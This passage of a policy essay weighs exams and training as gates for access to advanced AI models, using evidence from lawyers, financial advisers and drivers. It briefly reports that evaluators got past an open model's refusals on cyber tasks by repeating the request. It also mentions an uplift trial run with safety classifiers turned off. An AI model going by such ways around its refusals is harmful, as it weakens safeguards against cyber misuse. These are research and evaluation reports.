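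All the lawyers in these studies eventually passed the exam. People who never pass don't get a licence, so they have no disciplinary record. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* points out that they are more often from racial minorities and poorer backgrounds, and that some stop trying because they can't afford another attempt or the time off work. They might have behaved better than people who passed late. Anderson and Muller think the true discipline rate at very low scores is probably higher than their estimate, but accept that it could be lower.

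### Four states that began requiring the exam

Rule changes in four small US states allow a better comparison than exam scores do. Until the 1980s, each state let graduates of one of its law schools practise without taking the bar exam, an arrangement known as *diploma privilege*. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) uses the abolition of this privilege in all four states to estimate how the exam requirement affected the share of lawyers who later received public sanctions.

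The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Rozema took graduates of the four schools and compared those licensed before the change with those licensed after it. Sanctions could have become rarer or more common over those years for other reasons, for example because authorities everywhere became stricter. He therefore made the same comparison for lawyers in other states of the same region, where the exam requirement had stayed the same. The estimated effect is

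(after − before, in the four states) − (after − before, in the comparison states).

This gives the right answer only if sanctions would have followed the same trend in both groups without the reform.

Rozema found no clear difference in public sanctions during the first ten years of a lawyer's career. According to his conclusion, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), 1.7% of lawyers licensed without the bar exam had been sanctioned by then, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of those who had passed it. Within 25 years, the exam requirement reduced the share sanctioned from 5.1% to 3.9%, or by about a quarter.

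The estimate combines the effects of exclusion and learning. After the reform, graduates had to study for the exam, and those who never passed could not practise. Either change could lower the sanction rate among licensed lawyers. No group studied for the exam and then received licences regardless of the result, so the two effects can't be separated. The estimate also covers only people with a licence, so it corresponds to the misuse rate among people admitted to an access tier. It omits any harm that people without a licence did in other jobs.

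Rozema notes that the states also changed other licensing rules at around the same time, including adding an exam on ethics and barring people with felony convictions. According to *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, all four states adopted the ethics exam, and a separate, larger study by Rozema estimated that adopting it lowered misconduct by 20%. If that is roughly right, the ethics exam could account for most of the fall of about a quarter. But the two studies differ in scope, so one result can't safely be subtracted from the other.

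The same article objects that the difference appeared too late, since an exam that improved lawyers should have shown its effect soon after they sat it. This seems a better objection to the idea that the exam teaches lawyers something than to the idea that it keeps out careless people. People forget what they crammed for a test, but the carelessness that makes someone fail can last a whole career. A real difference would also be hard to detect early on, when few lawyers have a disciplinary record. Anderson and Muller found almost no discipline in California in the first ten years of practice, followed by an increase of about 0.15 percentage points a year.

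Wisconsin still exempts graduates of its two law schools from the bar exam. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* reports that these graduates make up 62.9% of the state's active resident lawyers and accounted for 62.0% of its 666 public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019. The state's complaint rate, 7.4 per 100 lawyers a year, is almost the same as the average of 7.3 across the states with data. If the exam kept out many risky people, the exempt graduates should have done worse. But the two schools, which Wisconsin's lawyers think highly of, may already do the screening that the exam does elsewhere. This would fit the Connecticut finding that the exam adds little information beyond grades and law school.

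In *Do Bar Exam Waivers Hurt Lawyer Quality?*, Cummings (2025) reviewed a newer study by Rozema and three co-authors. He concluded that admitting lawyers without the bar exam could lower lawyer quality, but that more research is needed to determine how significant this is.

### Higher pass marks

Even if an exam helps, making it harder may not. Frisby, Erman and Quintanilla compared states' bar exam pass marks with their disciplinary records from 2013 to 2018. They found no evidence that higher pass marks led to fewer complaints, charges or disciplinary actions, according to the abstract in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* Winick and Quintanilla (2020), in *Examining the California Cut Score*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of 48 jurisdictions.

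Anderson and Muller consider such comparisons close to worthless, because states differ in how they investigate and punish lawyers. Arizona receives 17.8 complaints per 100 lawyers a year and Delaware 4.2, and lawyers' conduct is unlikely to differ that much between the two states. Differences of that size could easily hide a modest effect of the pass mark. Still, supporters of high pass marks have no comparison between states that supports their view, and their own evidence relies on estimated scores.

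These studies can help decide how strict a test for an access tier should be, but not whether to have one. They are consistent with an easy exam keeping out a few very weak candidates and a harder exam also keeping out others, most of whom would have been fine.

### What refused applicants can use instead

People who fail the exam to practise law have no lawful substitute for a licence, but people refused by an AI developer can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developers of these models cannot monitor or withdraw private copies.

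*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and finding vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

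Neither safeguards nor cost would stop many people. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. A full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Restricting access may still make sense when open models are only a few months behind, because a gap that short can conceal a large difference in ability. Some commentators conclude that it no longer does, as in the newsletter edition *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). AISI observed some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not treat its estimate of the gap as a sign that open models will soon repeat those jumps. The jump matters specifically for the restricted models. The estimate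 is also several months old, and developers on both sides have released stronger models since.

A rough calculation shows what such a lag could mean for *s*, the share of refused applicants' incidents that happen anyway. Suppose a tier offers the same model for a year, its misuse is spread evenly over the year, and refused applicants who would misuse it switch to an open model on the day an equal one appears. If that takes *L* months, then

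s = (12 − L) / 12.

A lag of four months makes *s* 67%, and a lag of seven months makes it 42%. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the two tests prevented equally many incidents when *s* was 49%, which is between these values. The lag is therefore measured too imprecisely to tell whether a test that excludes people or a course that teaches them would prevent more incidents, even under these simple assumptions. If the developer keeps adding better models to the tier, refused people never quite catch up and *s* is lower.

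How much exclusion helps also depends heavily on the type of misuse. A careless tester who loses access can still probe a stranger's machine by accident with almost any tool. Finding a new flaw in well-defended software may require the strongest model available, so exclusion probably has the greatest effect on this kind of harm. Even a delay may help, since AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and they may fix the flaw before an open model can find it.

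The size of the lag is unclear for biology. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological capabilities when it describes the danger of removable safeguards, but its figure of four to seven months comes from AISI and covers only cybersecurity. AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities, so any estimate of *s* for a biology tier would be a guess.

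### The cost of refusing harmless people

A *false exclusion* is a refusal of someone who would have caused no harm. Tests produce many of these whenever misuse is rare, even if failing is a good predictor. If a share *p* of those who fail would each have caused one incident, then the number of people refused for every incident prevented is

1 / (p × (1 − s)).

Anderson and Muller put the chance of being disciplined at some point in a career at 19% for someone who scores 1330. At that rate, and assuming no substitution, the state would refuse about five people to prevent one from being disciplined, and the other four would never have had a disciplinary record. If 1% of those who fail an AI test would cause an incident, and half of those incidents would happen anyway, the developer has to refuse 200 people for each incident it prevents.

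In cybersecurity, some people who fail the test would have used the model to find and fix flaws, and those flaws remain while they lack access. When the US government moved to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter shows that defenders value access, but it doesn't measure the loss from failing a test, because the restriction didn't involve a test and losing a model altogether is worse than losing one tier.

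Anthropic's eligibility rules for Red Team Access also exclude some skilled people, such as freelance penetration testers. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Even after approval, users may find that the safeguards block permitted work.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who fail the test, which reduces these losses but also weakens exclusion. The AI company Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Criminals may benefit more than defenders, though, because they don't need anyone's approval to use a model. A bank's security team may need its employer's approval before it can run an unfamiliar model on internal systems.

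Winick and Quintanilla found that higher pass marks on the bar exam widen racial disparities among new lawyers. Part of the reason is that Black and Hispanic candidates more often fail once and never retake it. In an older national study cited in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, this happened to about 2% of white candidates, 5% of Hispanic candidates and nearly 11% of Black candidates. Iowa's bar once estimated the total cost from graduation to admission at $29,000. A test that people can retake at their own expense partly selects for money and free time, and neither is obviously related to how carefully someone will use a model.

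### Retakes

Allowing retakes means fewer people are wrongly excluded, but it also lets in more of the people the test is meant to keep out. The table assumes a careful applicant has an 80% chance of passing each attempt and a careless one 20%, and everyone who fails retries as often as the rules allow.

| Attempts allowed | Careful applicants who get in | Careless applicants who get in |
|---|---|---|
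| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% |

A second attempt lets in most of the careful people who failed the first time. Only 4% of them are then still excluded, so further attempts help careless people far more. With no limit on attempts, everyone eventually gets in and the test only delays them. Real applicants are less persistent and their chances change between attempts, but a limit of two or three attempts would still keep out many of the people the test is meant to exclude, while correcting most mistaken rejections.

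When Kinsler counted, thirty-two states had no limit on bar exam attempts, and only seven had a hard limit. Kinsler wants a maximum of three attempts everywhere. Crown reports in *Mississippi Supreme Court Ends Unlimited Bar Exam Attempts With Four Strike Rule* that Mississippi recently ended unlimited attempts. The chair of the state's admissions board argued that most people who retake the exam are not minimally competent, whatever remedial help they get. If she is right, those candidates learn little from trying again. Anthropic requires a seven-day wait before reapplying, which gives applicants time to find a better document but hardly enough to change their habits.

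Pass rates for a single sitting can make an exam seem to exclude more people than it does. Only 40.7% of candidates passed California's bar exam in July 2018. But nationally, nearly 90% of 2017 graduates of accredited law schools passed a bar exam within two years, and an earlier study put the share who eventually passed at 95%.

These figures allow a rough check on Rozema's result. Suppose the exam kept out 10% of graduates and changed nobody's conduct. For the sanction rate to fall from 5.1% to 3.9%, those 10% would have needed a rate of about 16% within 25 years, four times that of everyone else. If the exam kept out only 5%, they would have needed a rate of 28%. The rate for California's repeat takers was a little over 12%, even after 35 years. People who never pass may be more prone to misconduct than people who pass late, and pass rates in the four states in the 1980s may have been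 lower. But exclusion could explain the whole decline only if the exam was remarkably good at keeping out the people who would have been sanctioned, so some of the decline probably came from the other rule changes or from what graduates learned.

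## Whether preparing for a test changes conduct

If studying for an exam made some law graduates behave better, they must have learned something that mattered in practice. Preparing for a test can teach technical skill, the rules, and what conduct is acceptable. Studying for most exams teaches a mixture of these, but each affects a different kind of misuse.

Technical skill can prevent accidents caused by mishandling a tool. A security tester who understands how her scan works can keep it from overloading a hospital's server. But if her target list is wrong, she will probe a stranger's machines however skilled she is. Skill is also useful to people who mean harm, which the next section discusses.

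Knowing the rules can keep people from accidentally exceeding their permission, but only if they want to follow the rules. A tester may believe that a client's consent covers every machine the client uses, including those it rents from another company. A tester who has learned otherwise will check who owns each machine.

A sense of acceptable conduct matters most for opportunistic misuse. A consultant who breaks into a client's mail server over an unpaid invoice knows he doesn't have permission. The belief that people in his profession don't do such things, or the thought of what his colleagues would say, might have stopped him.

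A gang member who applies through a front company can learn the right answers to ethics questions and give them in the exam.

### An exam that dropped 30 questions on rules and ethics

The best evidence that the content of an exam affects conduct comes from investment advisers in the United States. Financial representatives who want to sell investment advice must pass a set of exams, including the Series 66. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, designs this exam. Before 2010, 80 of its 100 questions covered rules and ethics, and 20 covered technical material, such as capital market theory. From 1 January 2010, each part had 50 questions.

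According to NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline*, 30 questions in the smaller rules section covered securities law, such as who has to register and what powers regulators have. The other 20 covered ethical practice and duties to clients, including excessive trading, borrowing money from clients and insider trading. Candidates for the older version presumably spent more time on this kind of material.

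Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used the change to estimate how coverage of rules and ethics affects misconduct. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers at US broker-dealers between 2007 and 2017 (Sutherland 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*). About 8% of people in these jobs have misconduct on their public record, ranging from failing to tell a client about a risk to theft. The researchers counted records such as customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and court cases (Ethics Unwrapped, *Can Ethics Be Taught*).

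Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. For example, two advisers might have worked in the same office in 2014, one having passed the older version in 2009 and the other the newer version in 2011. Those who had passed the older version were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year than those who had passed the newer one.

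This is similar to the 20% fall in misconduct that Rozema estimated for the lawyers' ethics exam, and to the 26% fall in incidents under the invented Test B. A learning effect of that size is therefore plausible, at least in these professions.

Both groups took a 100-question exam with at least 50 questions on rules and ethics, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of having an exam. It doesn't isolate the effect of studying ethics either, because NASAA replaced the rules questions it removed with technical ones. If the extra technical study made misconduct easier, that would also be part of the difference. Designers of a test for an access tier face the same trade-off, since applicants who spend more time studying exploit techniques have less time to study authorisation.

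### Whether the two groups differed anyway

Comparing people who all passed avoids the main problem with the studies of lawyers' exam results, which compared people who found the exam easy with people who struggled. The date determined which version of the Series 66 an adviser took. The advisers in each comparison worked for the same employer in the same place and year, so they also had much the same supervision, clients and sales pressure. The accountability effect can therefore hardly explain the difference.

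Using the date creates other problems. By 2014, the adviser who passed in 2009 has two more years' experience than her colleague and started in a different economic climate. The researchers controlled for experience and, according to Ethics Unwrapped, for gender, upbringing and formative career experiences.

The pass mark also rose on the same day, from 71% to 75% (Hill, 2010, *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations*). This change alone cannot explain why advisers who passed from 2010 onwards behaved worse, because a stricter exam might keep out more careless people and so improve conduct. The higher mark may even have hidden part of the effect.

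However, it and the new mix of questions together changed who could pass. The last two rows of the table follow from the other three.

| | Until 2009 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on rules and ethics | 80 | 50 |
| Technical questions | 20 | 50 |
| Correct answers needed to pass | 71 | 75 |
| Fewest correct answers on rules and ethics that allow a pass | 51 of 80 (64%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
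| Fewest correct technical answers that allow a pass | 0 of 20 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Under the new version, a candidate who got every finance question right could get half of the questions on rules and ethics wrong and still become an adviser. Few candidates are that uneven, but the change favoured people who were strong on finance and weak on the rules. If such people also care less about following rules, some of the extra misconduct is due to who passed the test rather than what they learned.

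Candidates could also choose when to sit the exam. Hedge Fund Law Blog reported the higher pass mark before it took effect and predicted in its headline that pass rates would plummet. Well-organised people may have hurried to take the older version, which would make it look better than it was. People who doubted they could pass the harder version may have hurried too, which would probably make the older one look worse than it was. This should matter mainly for people who took the exam shortly before or after the change.

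Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the change to the exam seems to have affected advisers' perception of acceptable conduct, not only their knowledge of specific rules or who qualified. To separate perception from knowledge, they looked at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit. Advisers know that stealing from a client is wrong whichever version of the exam they took, so extra knowledge of the rules should make no difference to theft. But advisers who had taken the newer version committed more of these offences too.

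That is good evidence against the idea that the newer advisers simply didn't know the rules. It is weaker evidence against selection, because people who care little about rules might also be more willing to steal. Learning looks like the better explanation for most of the difference, because the two groups were otherwise so alike, but selection could explain some of it.

### Advisers who responded least

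The version of the exam mattered most for the least experienced advisers. It had little or no effect on people who had already committed misconduct in their earlier job as financial representatives. Sutherland calls this "priming", meaning that early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later.

This pattern is consistent with learning, since newcomers have fewer habits of their own. But selection could produce a similar pattern. Experienced candidates have often picked up the rules at work, so the mix of questions may hardly affect which of them pass, but it could greatly affect which beginners do.

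Walsh also reports in *Can ethics be taught?* that advisers in firms where misconduct was common were often unaffected by which version of the test they took. Sutherland suggested in a statement published by MIT Sloan that ethics training works by making people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. That would help explain both exceptions. Someone with a record of misconduct has less reputation to protect, and someone whose colleagues all break the rules may feel little shame in doing the same.

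Advisers who had taken the older version were also more likely to leave a firm in trouble. They were the most likely to leave the bank Wells Fargo when its practice of opening fake accounts became public and, according to Walsh, 6.5% more likely to leave firms before a major scandal. This is good for the advisers but not necessarily for anyone who deals with the firm. In Anthropic's Red Team Access, the organisation holds the access, so if its most scrupulous testers resign, the remaining testers still have it. A developer might want to ask why a firm's certified staff have all left.

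If these findings carry over to AI, the current programmes ask for certificates from the people who would learn least from a test. Members of the security teams in Red Team Access have mostly formed their habits already, while Defense Access, which has no test, probably attracts more beginners. Still, people who took the Series 66 had worked in the industry for five years on average, so a mid-career exam may still change conduct.

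### Eight minutes of training for new drivers

The adviser study concerned rules and ethics. A large trial with new drivers in California covered technical skill and had a cleaner design, because nobody in it could fail.

For *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (2016), Thomas, Rilea and colleagues recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test at one of six licensing offices. Some of them completed RAPT, a computer program that teaches new drivers to anticipate hazards. These trainees looked at photographs taken from the driver's seat and clicked where they would look. In one sequence, a hedge hides a pedestrian crossing. If a trainee missed the hazard, the program repeated the sequence, and after a second miss it circled the hazard and explained it. The training took about eight minutes on average, and the whole session,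 including a test before and after, took less than 18 minutes. The comparison group took only the first test and got no feedback.

Each office ran one program one week and the other the next, with the northern and southern offices on opposite schedules. This should work nearly as well as randomising individuals, provided teenagers didn't choose their test date according to the program, and they had no obvious way to do so. The two groups were similar in age, sex and the crash rates of their home areas.

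Thomas and colleagues counted everyone in their assigned group, including 122 people who didn't finish the training. Most of these people had completed the first test and had done worse on it than the others, so leaving them out would have made the trained group look more capable than it was.

Everyone in the trial already had a licence and kept it whatever their score, so the test could not have reduced crashes by excluding drivers. Any real difference in crashes must come from the session itself.

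Over the following year, the trained group had 0.082 crashes per driver and the comparison group 0.089, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But trained men had a crash rate 23.7% lower than untrained men, with 107 crashes against 139 in groups of almost the same size. Trained women had a rate 10.7% higher than untrained women, which could easily be chance.

The difference between the sexes is hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues had planned to compare men and women but did not expect them to differ, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Even among men, only those aged 17 and 18 benefited, and the trained 16-year-olds had slightly more crashes than the untrained ones. The training also had no clear effect on how long people drove before their first crash. Men may have benefited more because they drive farther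 and faster, which gives them more crashes to avoid. But the result could also be due to chance, since a trial that splits its participants into enough groups will often find an effect in one of them.

The trainees' test scores rose from about two hazards out of nine to almost seven, but neither their scores nor their improvement predicted who crashed. The second test used the same pictures as the first, so people may have scored well only because they remembered where to click. A developer cannot tell from exam results whether a course prevents misuse.

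Traffic violations are a closer match than crashes for deliberate rule-breaking, because people usually choose to speed. None of the analyses found that the training affected violations. The state supplied only a total for each driver, which counted a broken tail light as well as drunk driving, so the analyses could have missed an effect on one kind of offence. But Thomas and colleagues point out that the result isn't surprising, because RAPT did not cover traffic law. It taught people to spot hidden pedestrians, and there is no obvious reason why that would make them obey speed limits.

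### Attempts to repeat the result

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, started a replication in 2017. TRB's *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens*, an entry in a transport research database, describes an improved design in which the comparison group gets unrelated training of about the same length. That would show whether the hazard lessons matter or whether any safety session makes new drivers more careful for a while. According to GHSA's project page of the same name, COVID-19 delayed the work and a final report was due in 2023. TRB's entry gives a completion date of December 2024 but still lists the project as active and has no results.

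NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statement* (December 2025) said that only one hazard-anticipation programme had been shown to reduce crashes, and that nobody had replicated the larger benefit for men. A second replication is under way in Delaware's high schools, with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. According to the Delaware Department of Education's *Evaluation of a Co-Designed Implementation and Replication Study of Hazard Perception Training* (2026), training was due to start in August 2025, and results on crashes and violations are due in December 2027.

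The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a newer trial that measured driving behavior but not crashes. Researchers randomly assigned 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State to hazard training or no training. The trained group's average score on a hazard test rose from 40% to 63%, and they had kept the skill when retested 65 days later. A phone app recorded 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles in the trained group than in the untrained group.

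This is more encouraging than a higher score, because drivers have some choice about whether to let a phone distract them. But about a third of the participants never installed the app, and those who did may have been more conscientious. The report's summary gives no results for speeding or hard braking, which the app also recorded. The National Academies recommend further research with crash and citation data.

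Most other research on hazard training measures only test scores. In its guide to road safety measures, NHTSA describes a review of 19 studies of young drivers. Hazard skills improved in all 19, but none measured crashes.

### Why training often fails

Driver training in general has a poor record. According to *The effect of driver improvement interventions on crash involvement*, several meta-analyses covering hundreds of thousands of drivers found an average effect on crashes close to zero. The paper argues that this may be too pessimistic, because the studies counted every crash, including those caused by other people, which a course cannot prevent.

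The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose half of the incidents recorded in an access tier come from stolen accounts, and a course halves the incidents that users cause themselves. The total then falls by only a quarter. In a small tier, a researcher could easily miss a change of that size and conclude that the course had failed.

The content of a course seems to matter more than whether there is one. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. Courses that gave drivers more insight into traffic and their own limits did better, though not reliably. Similarly, misconduct in the adviser study rose after technical questions replaced some of the exam's ethics questions.

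Selection can also make a driving course look effective. *Safety Benefits of teenSMART Driver Training* (2020) treats insurers' discounts for graduates of the course as a sign that it works. But an insurer can offer the discount without knowing why graduates crash less. If careful families are more likely to buy the course, the discount makes commercial sense even if nobody learns anything from the course.

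The people who most need training may gain the least from it. *Effectiveness of Training Interventions on the Hazard Anticipation for Young Drivers* (Zhang, Valluru and colleagues, 2017), a driving simulator study, found that thrill-seeking drivers gained less from hazard training than others. According to the title of a later paper by Zhang, which NHTSA cites, training works only on careful drivers. The agency considers the question open and is planning a simulator study with 168 new drivers to see who benefits. The California trial complicates this pattern, because only men seemed to gain, and men tend to crash more than women. Still, together with the finding about advisers with a record of misconduct, these studies suggest that a course may do little for the riskiest users.

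This would change the example with 10,000 applicants, in which Test B halved misuse among careless people and had no effect on careful ones. Suppose the course instead lowers the careful users' incident rate from 1% to 0.5% and leaves the careless users' rate at 10%. If everyone gets access, the course prevents 45 incidents, almost as many as the 50 prevented in the original example, because the small improvement applies to nine times as many people.

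The reversed course also combines better with screening. Among the people who pass Test A, it prevents 36 incidents, compared with 10 for the original course. A developer that screens applicants well should therefore care a lot about whether training improves people who are already careful.

### What a test for AI access would need to contain

The offensive security certificates that Anthropic accepts resemble the technical part of the Series 66 more than the part on rules and ethics. Some of the courses for these certificates may well teach people to get written permission, but the evidence from advisers and drivers gives little reason to expect that technical skill alone improves conduct.

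A test meant to teach applicants would need questions about permission. For example, it could show them a client's target list that includes two addresses belonging to another company, along with a contract from the previous year and the ownership records for each address, and ask what they would do before starting. Like RAPT, the program could then point out what they had missed and explain why it mattered. Accepting a certificate earned years ago would not give applicants this feedback.

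The test should also cover the developer's own rules, such as Anthropic's requirement of a second approval for client work, because a general security course would not teach them. A few questions on these rules would probably prevent some violations, though many of those might be harmless.

A test needs a different kind of question to reduce opportunistic misuse. It might ask an applicant what she would do if a client refused to pay and still hadn't revoked her login, or if a colleague asked her to look up an ex-partner's messages. Almost everyone will know the right answer, so these questions will keep almost no one out. If they work, it is because people have thought about the situation before they are angry and facing it. The result for theft and fraud among advisers suggests that this is possible, but it came from a demanding exam with dozens of questions on rules and ethics, and a handful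 of questions might have no effect.

These questions should have their own pass mark. Otherwise a technically strong candidate can ignore them and still pass, as has been possible on the Series 66 since 2010.

Everyone who uses the model would have to take the test, as every adviser must, but most users in Red Team Access may never have taken one. Untested users can learn some things from certified colleagues, but they can also pick up the habits of a badly run firm. Such habits cancelled out the benefit of the older exam for many advisers.

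Since general lessons still help when refused applicants turn to another model, the developer could let everyone see the explanations, including those it refuses.

If a short module of this kind took 20 minutes, 10,000 applicants would spend about 3,300 hours on it. If it prevented 50 incidents, as in the example, that would be about 67 hours per incident prevented. If it were only a tenth as effective, it would take about 670 hours to prevent each incident, which could still be reasonable for attacks on hospitals but not for accidental scans that nobody notices. An exam that required 200 hours of study would take 600 times as long as the module, so it would have to prevent far more harm to be worth requiring for its learning effect alone.

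## How a test can increase harm

A competence test can increase harm if preparing for it makes an attacker more skilled. For example, a gang member who takes a penetration testing course to get his front company into an access tier may become more likely to succeed in an attack he was already planning. A test can also increase harm by letting in people who would otherwise have had no access, or by letting them in sooner. Passing can also make people overconfident, so that users check their own work less carefully or the developer checks its users less carefully.

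A test can widen access, because a developer may open a tier to some people only because the test exists. Anthropic's smaller testing firms are partly in this position, since certificates help them get into Red Team Access. If these firms would otherwise have no access, any extra misuse that access makes possible counts against the test. The example with 10,000 applicants could not show this effect, because everyone in it would have had access without the test.

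### Driving courses and earlier licences

The best evidence on wider access comes from driving courses that schools offer to make teenagers safer. These courses also make it easier to get a licence, and people without a licence rarely crash. The RAPT trial could not detect the effect of easier licensing because all its participants already had licences.

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) is a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Roberts and Kwan found three randomised trials, with 17,965 students in total, that compared a school driving course with no course.

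| Trial | Students | Crashed, with a course | Crashed, no course | Effect on licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 779 (all male) | 42% | 42% | No data |
| DeKalb County, United States | 16,338 | 27.5% | 26.7% | 87% got a licence early, against 84.3% |
| New Zealand | 848 | 16% | 14.5% | Males took 111 days instead of 300, females 105 instead of 415 |

By far the largest trial took place in DeKalb County, Georgia (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*). Researchers randomly assigned students to three groups of about 5,400 each. One group took the most advanced course developed up to that time, with over 70 hours of lessons in classrooms, in simulators, on a closed track and on the road. Another took a basic course of about 20 hours, which covered little more than how to pass the licence test. The third took no course.

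Of the 10,894 students who took either course, 3,000 crashed at least once in the next two to four years. At the control group's rate, about 2,914 would have. Chance could easily explain a difference of 86, and the results are compatible with anything from a 2% reduction in crashes to a 9% increase. The trial therefore makes a large benefit very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the courses caused crashes.

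Earlier licensing could explain the whole difference in crashes. About 4% more of the educated students got a licence early, and about 3% more of them crashed. The licensing effect might have been larger among ordinary teenagers, because the trial took only students who already wanted a licence as soon as possible. A later reanalysis, which Williams and colleagues consider more sophisticated, found that students assigned to the long course had a significantly higher risk of crashing than the control group.

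Roberts and Kwan recommended that schools offer such courses only as part of randomised trials. They were worried about a British programme of 50-minute talks by driving examiners, which included no driving and focused on the test. They calculated that if the talks raised the share of teenagers with a licence by 2%, another 27 teenagers a year might be killed or seriously injured.

### Why comparing only licensed drivers misleads

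The DeKalb courses looked better when researchers counted crashes per licensed driver. By this measure, both course groups had lower crash rates than the control group after six months, but the advantage later disappeared.

This comparison is invalid. Random assignment made the three groups alike at the start, but the students chose when to get a licence, and the courses influenced that choice. The licensed students in the educated groups were therefore no longer the same kind of people as those in the control group. Licensed students in the control group reported driving more, probably because the groups had different reasons for getting a licence, and people who drive more have more opportunities to crash, whatever they have learned. The 20-hour course also did as well as the 70-hour one, which is suspicious.

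A developer that counts misuse per approved user could make the same mistake. Suppose a tier has 1,000 regular users who cause 20 incidents a year. The developer then offers a course that lets people get access faster, and it attracts 500 occasional users who cause 5 incidents a year. The misuse rate falls from 2% to 1.67%, even though incidents have risen from 20 to 25 and nobody has learned anything from the course.

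From 1993, Louisiana required 15-year-olds who wanted a driving licence to take a 26-hour course, which cost several hundred dollars. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licences, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11% to 20%. But crashes per *licensed* 15-year-old rose, so anyone who looked only at licensed drivers would have concluded that the requirement had failed.

In Connecticut, by contrast, some high schools stopped offering driving courses. Licensing among 16- and 17-year-olds then fell by 73%, and crashes also fell substantially. Louisiana's course made it harder to get a licence, whereas Connecticut's had been a convenient way to get one. An exam that a developer adds to an open tier is like Louisiana's course, but one that lets people into a closed tier is more like Connecticut's.

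Some researchers think the DeKalb result has had too much influence. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, point out that a 2011 reanalysis found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months among students who had taken driver education. They also followed new drivers in Ohio, where applicants under 18 must take lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. Drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 in their first year, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18, who were exempt from these rules.

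The Ohio figures are also per licensed driver, though, and people who wait until 18 may differ from those who don't. Some may be unable to afford lessons, for example. Walshe and colleagues adjusted for the income and education levels of drivers' neighbourhoods, which reduced the difference but did not remove it. They could not adjust for each driver's own income, or separate the effect of the lessons from the effects of the practice and the waiting period.

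According to a paper from IIHS, a US road safety institute, the researcher Peck argued in 2011 that newer licensing rules have reduced the DeKalb problem. Many places now delay licences for all teenagers, so taking a course can no longer get them licensed as much sooner. An AI developer could similarly give everyone full access after the same waiting period, whether or not they hold a certificate. A certificate would then not let anyone in sooner, although it could still let in more people.

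Wider access also has benefits. Earlier driving licences gave teenagers more mobility, and giving more people access to a model lets more defenders find and fix flaws. A developer may reasonably accept some extra misuse for these benefits, but it shouldn't then describe the test as a way to reduce misuse.

### What models add for novices

Whether preparing for a test makes dangerous people more dangerous depends partly on how skill and AI models work together. *Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task. Most uplift studies are about biology, where developers have been especially worried about novices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological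 weapons.

The largest laboratory trial found that AI models helped novices little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

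With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with models got further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

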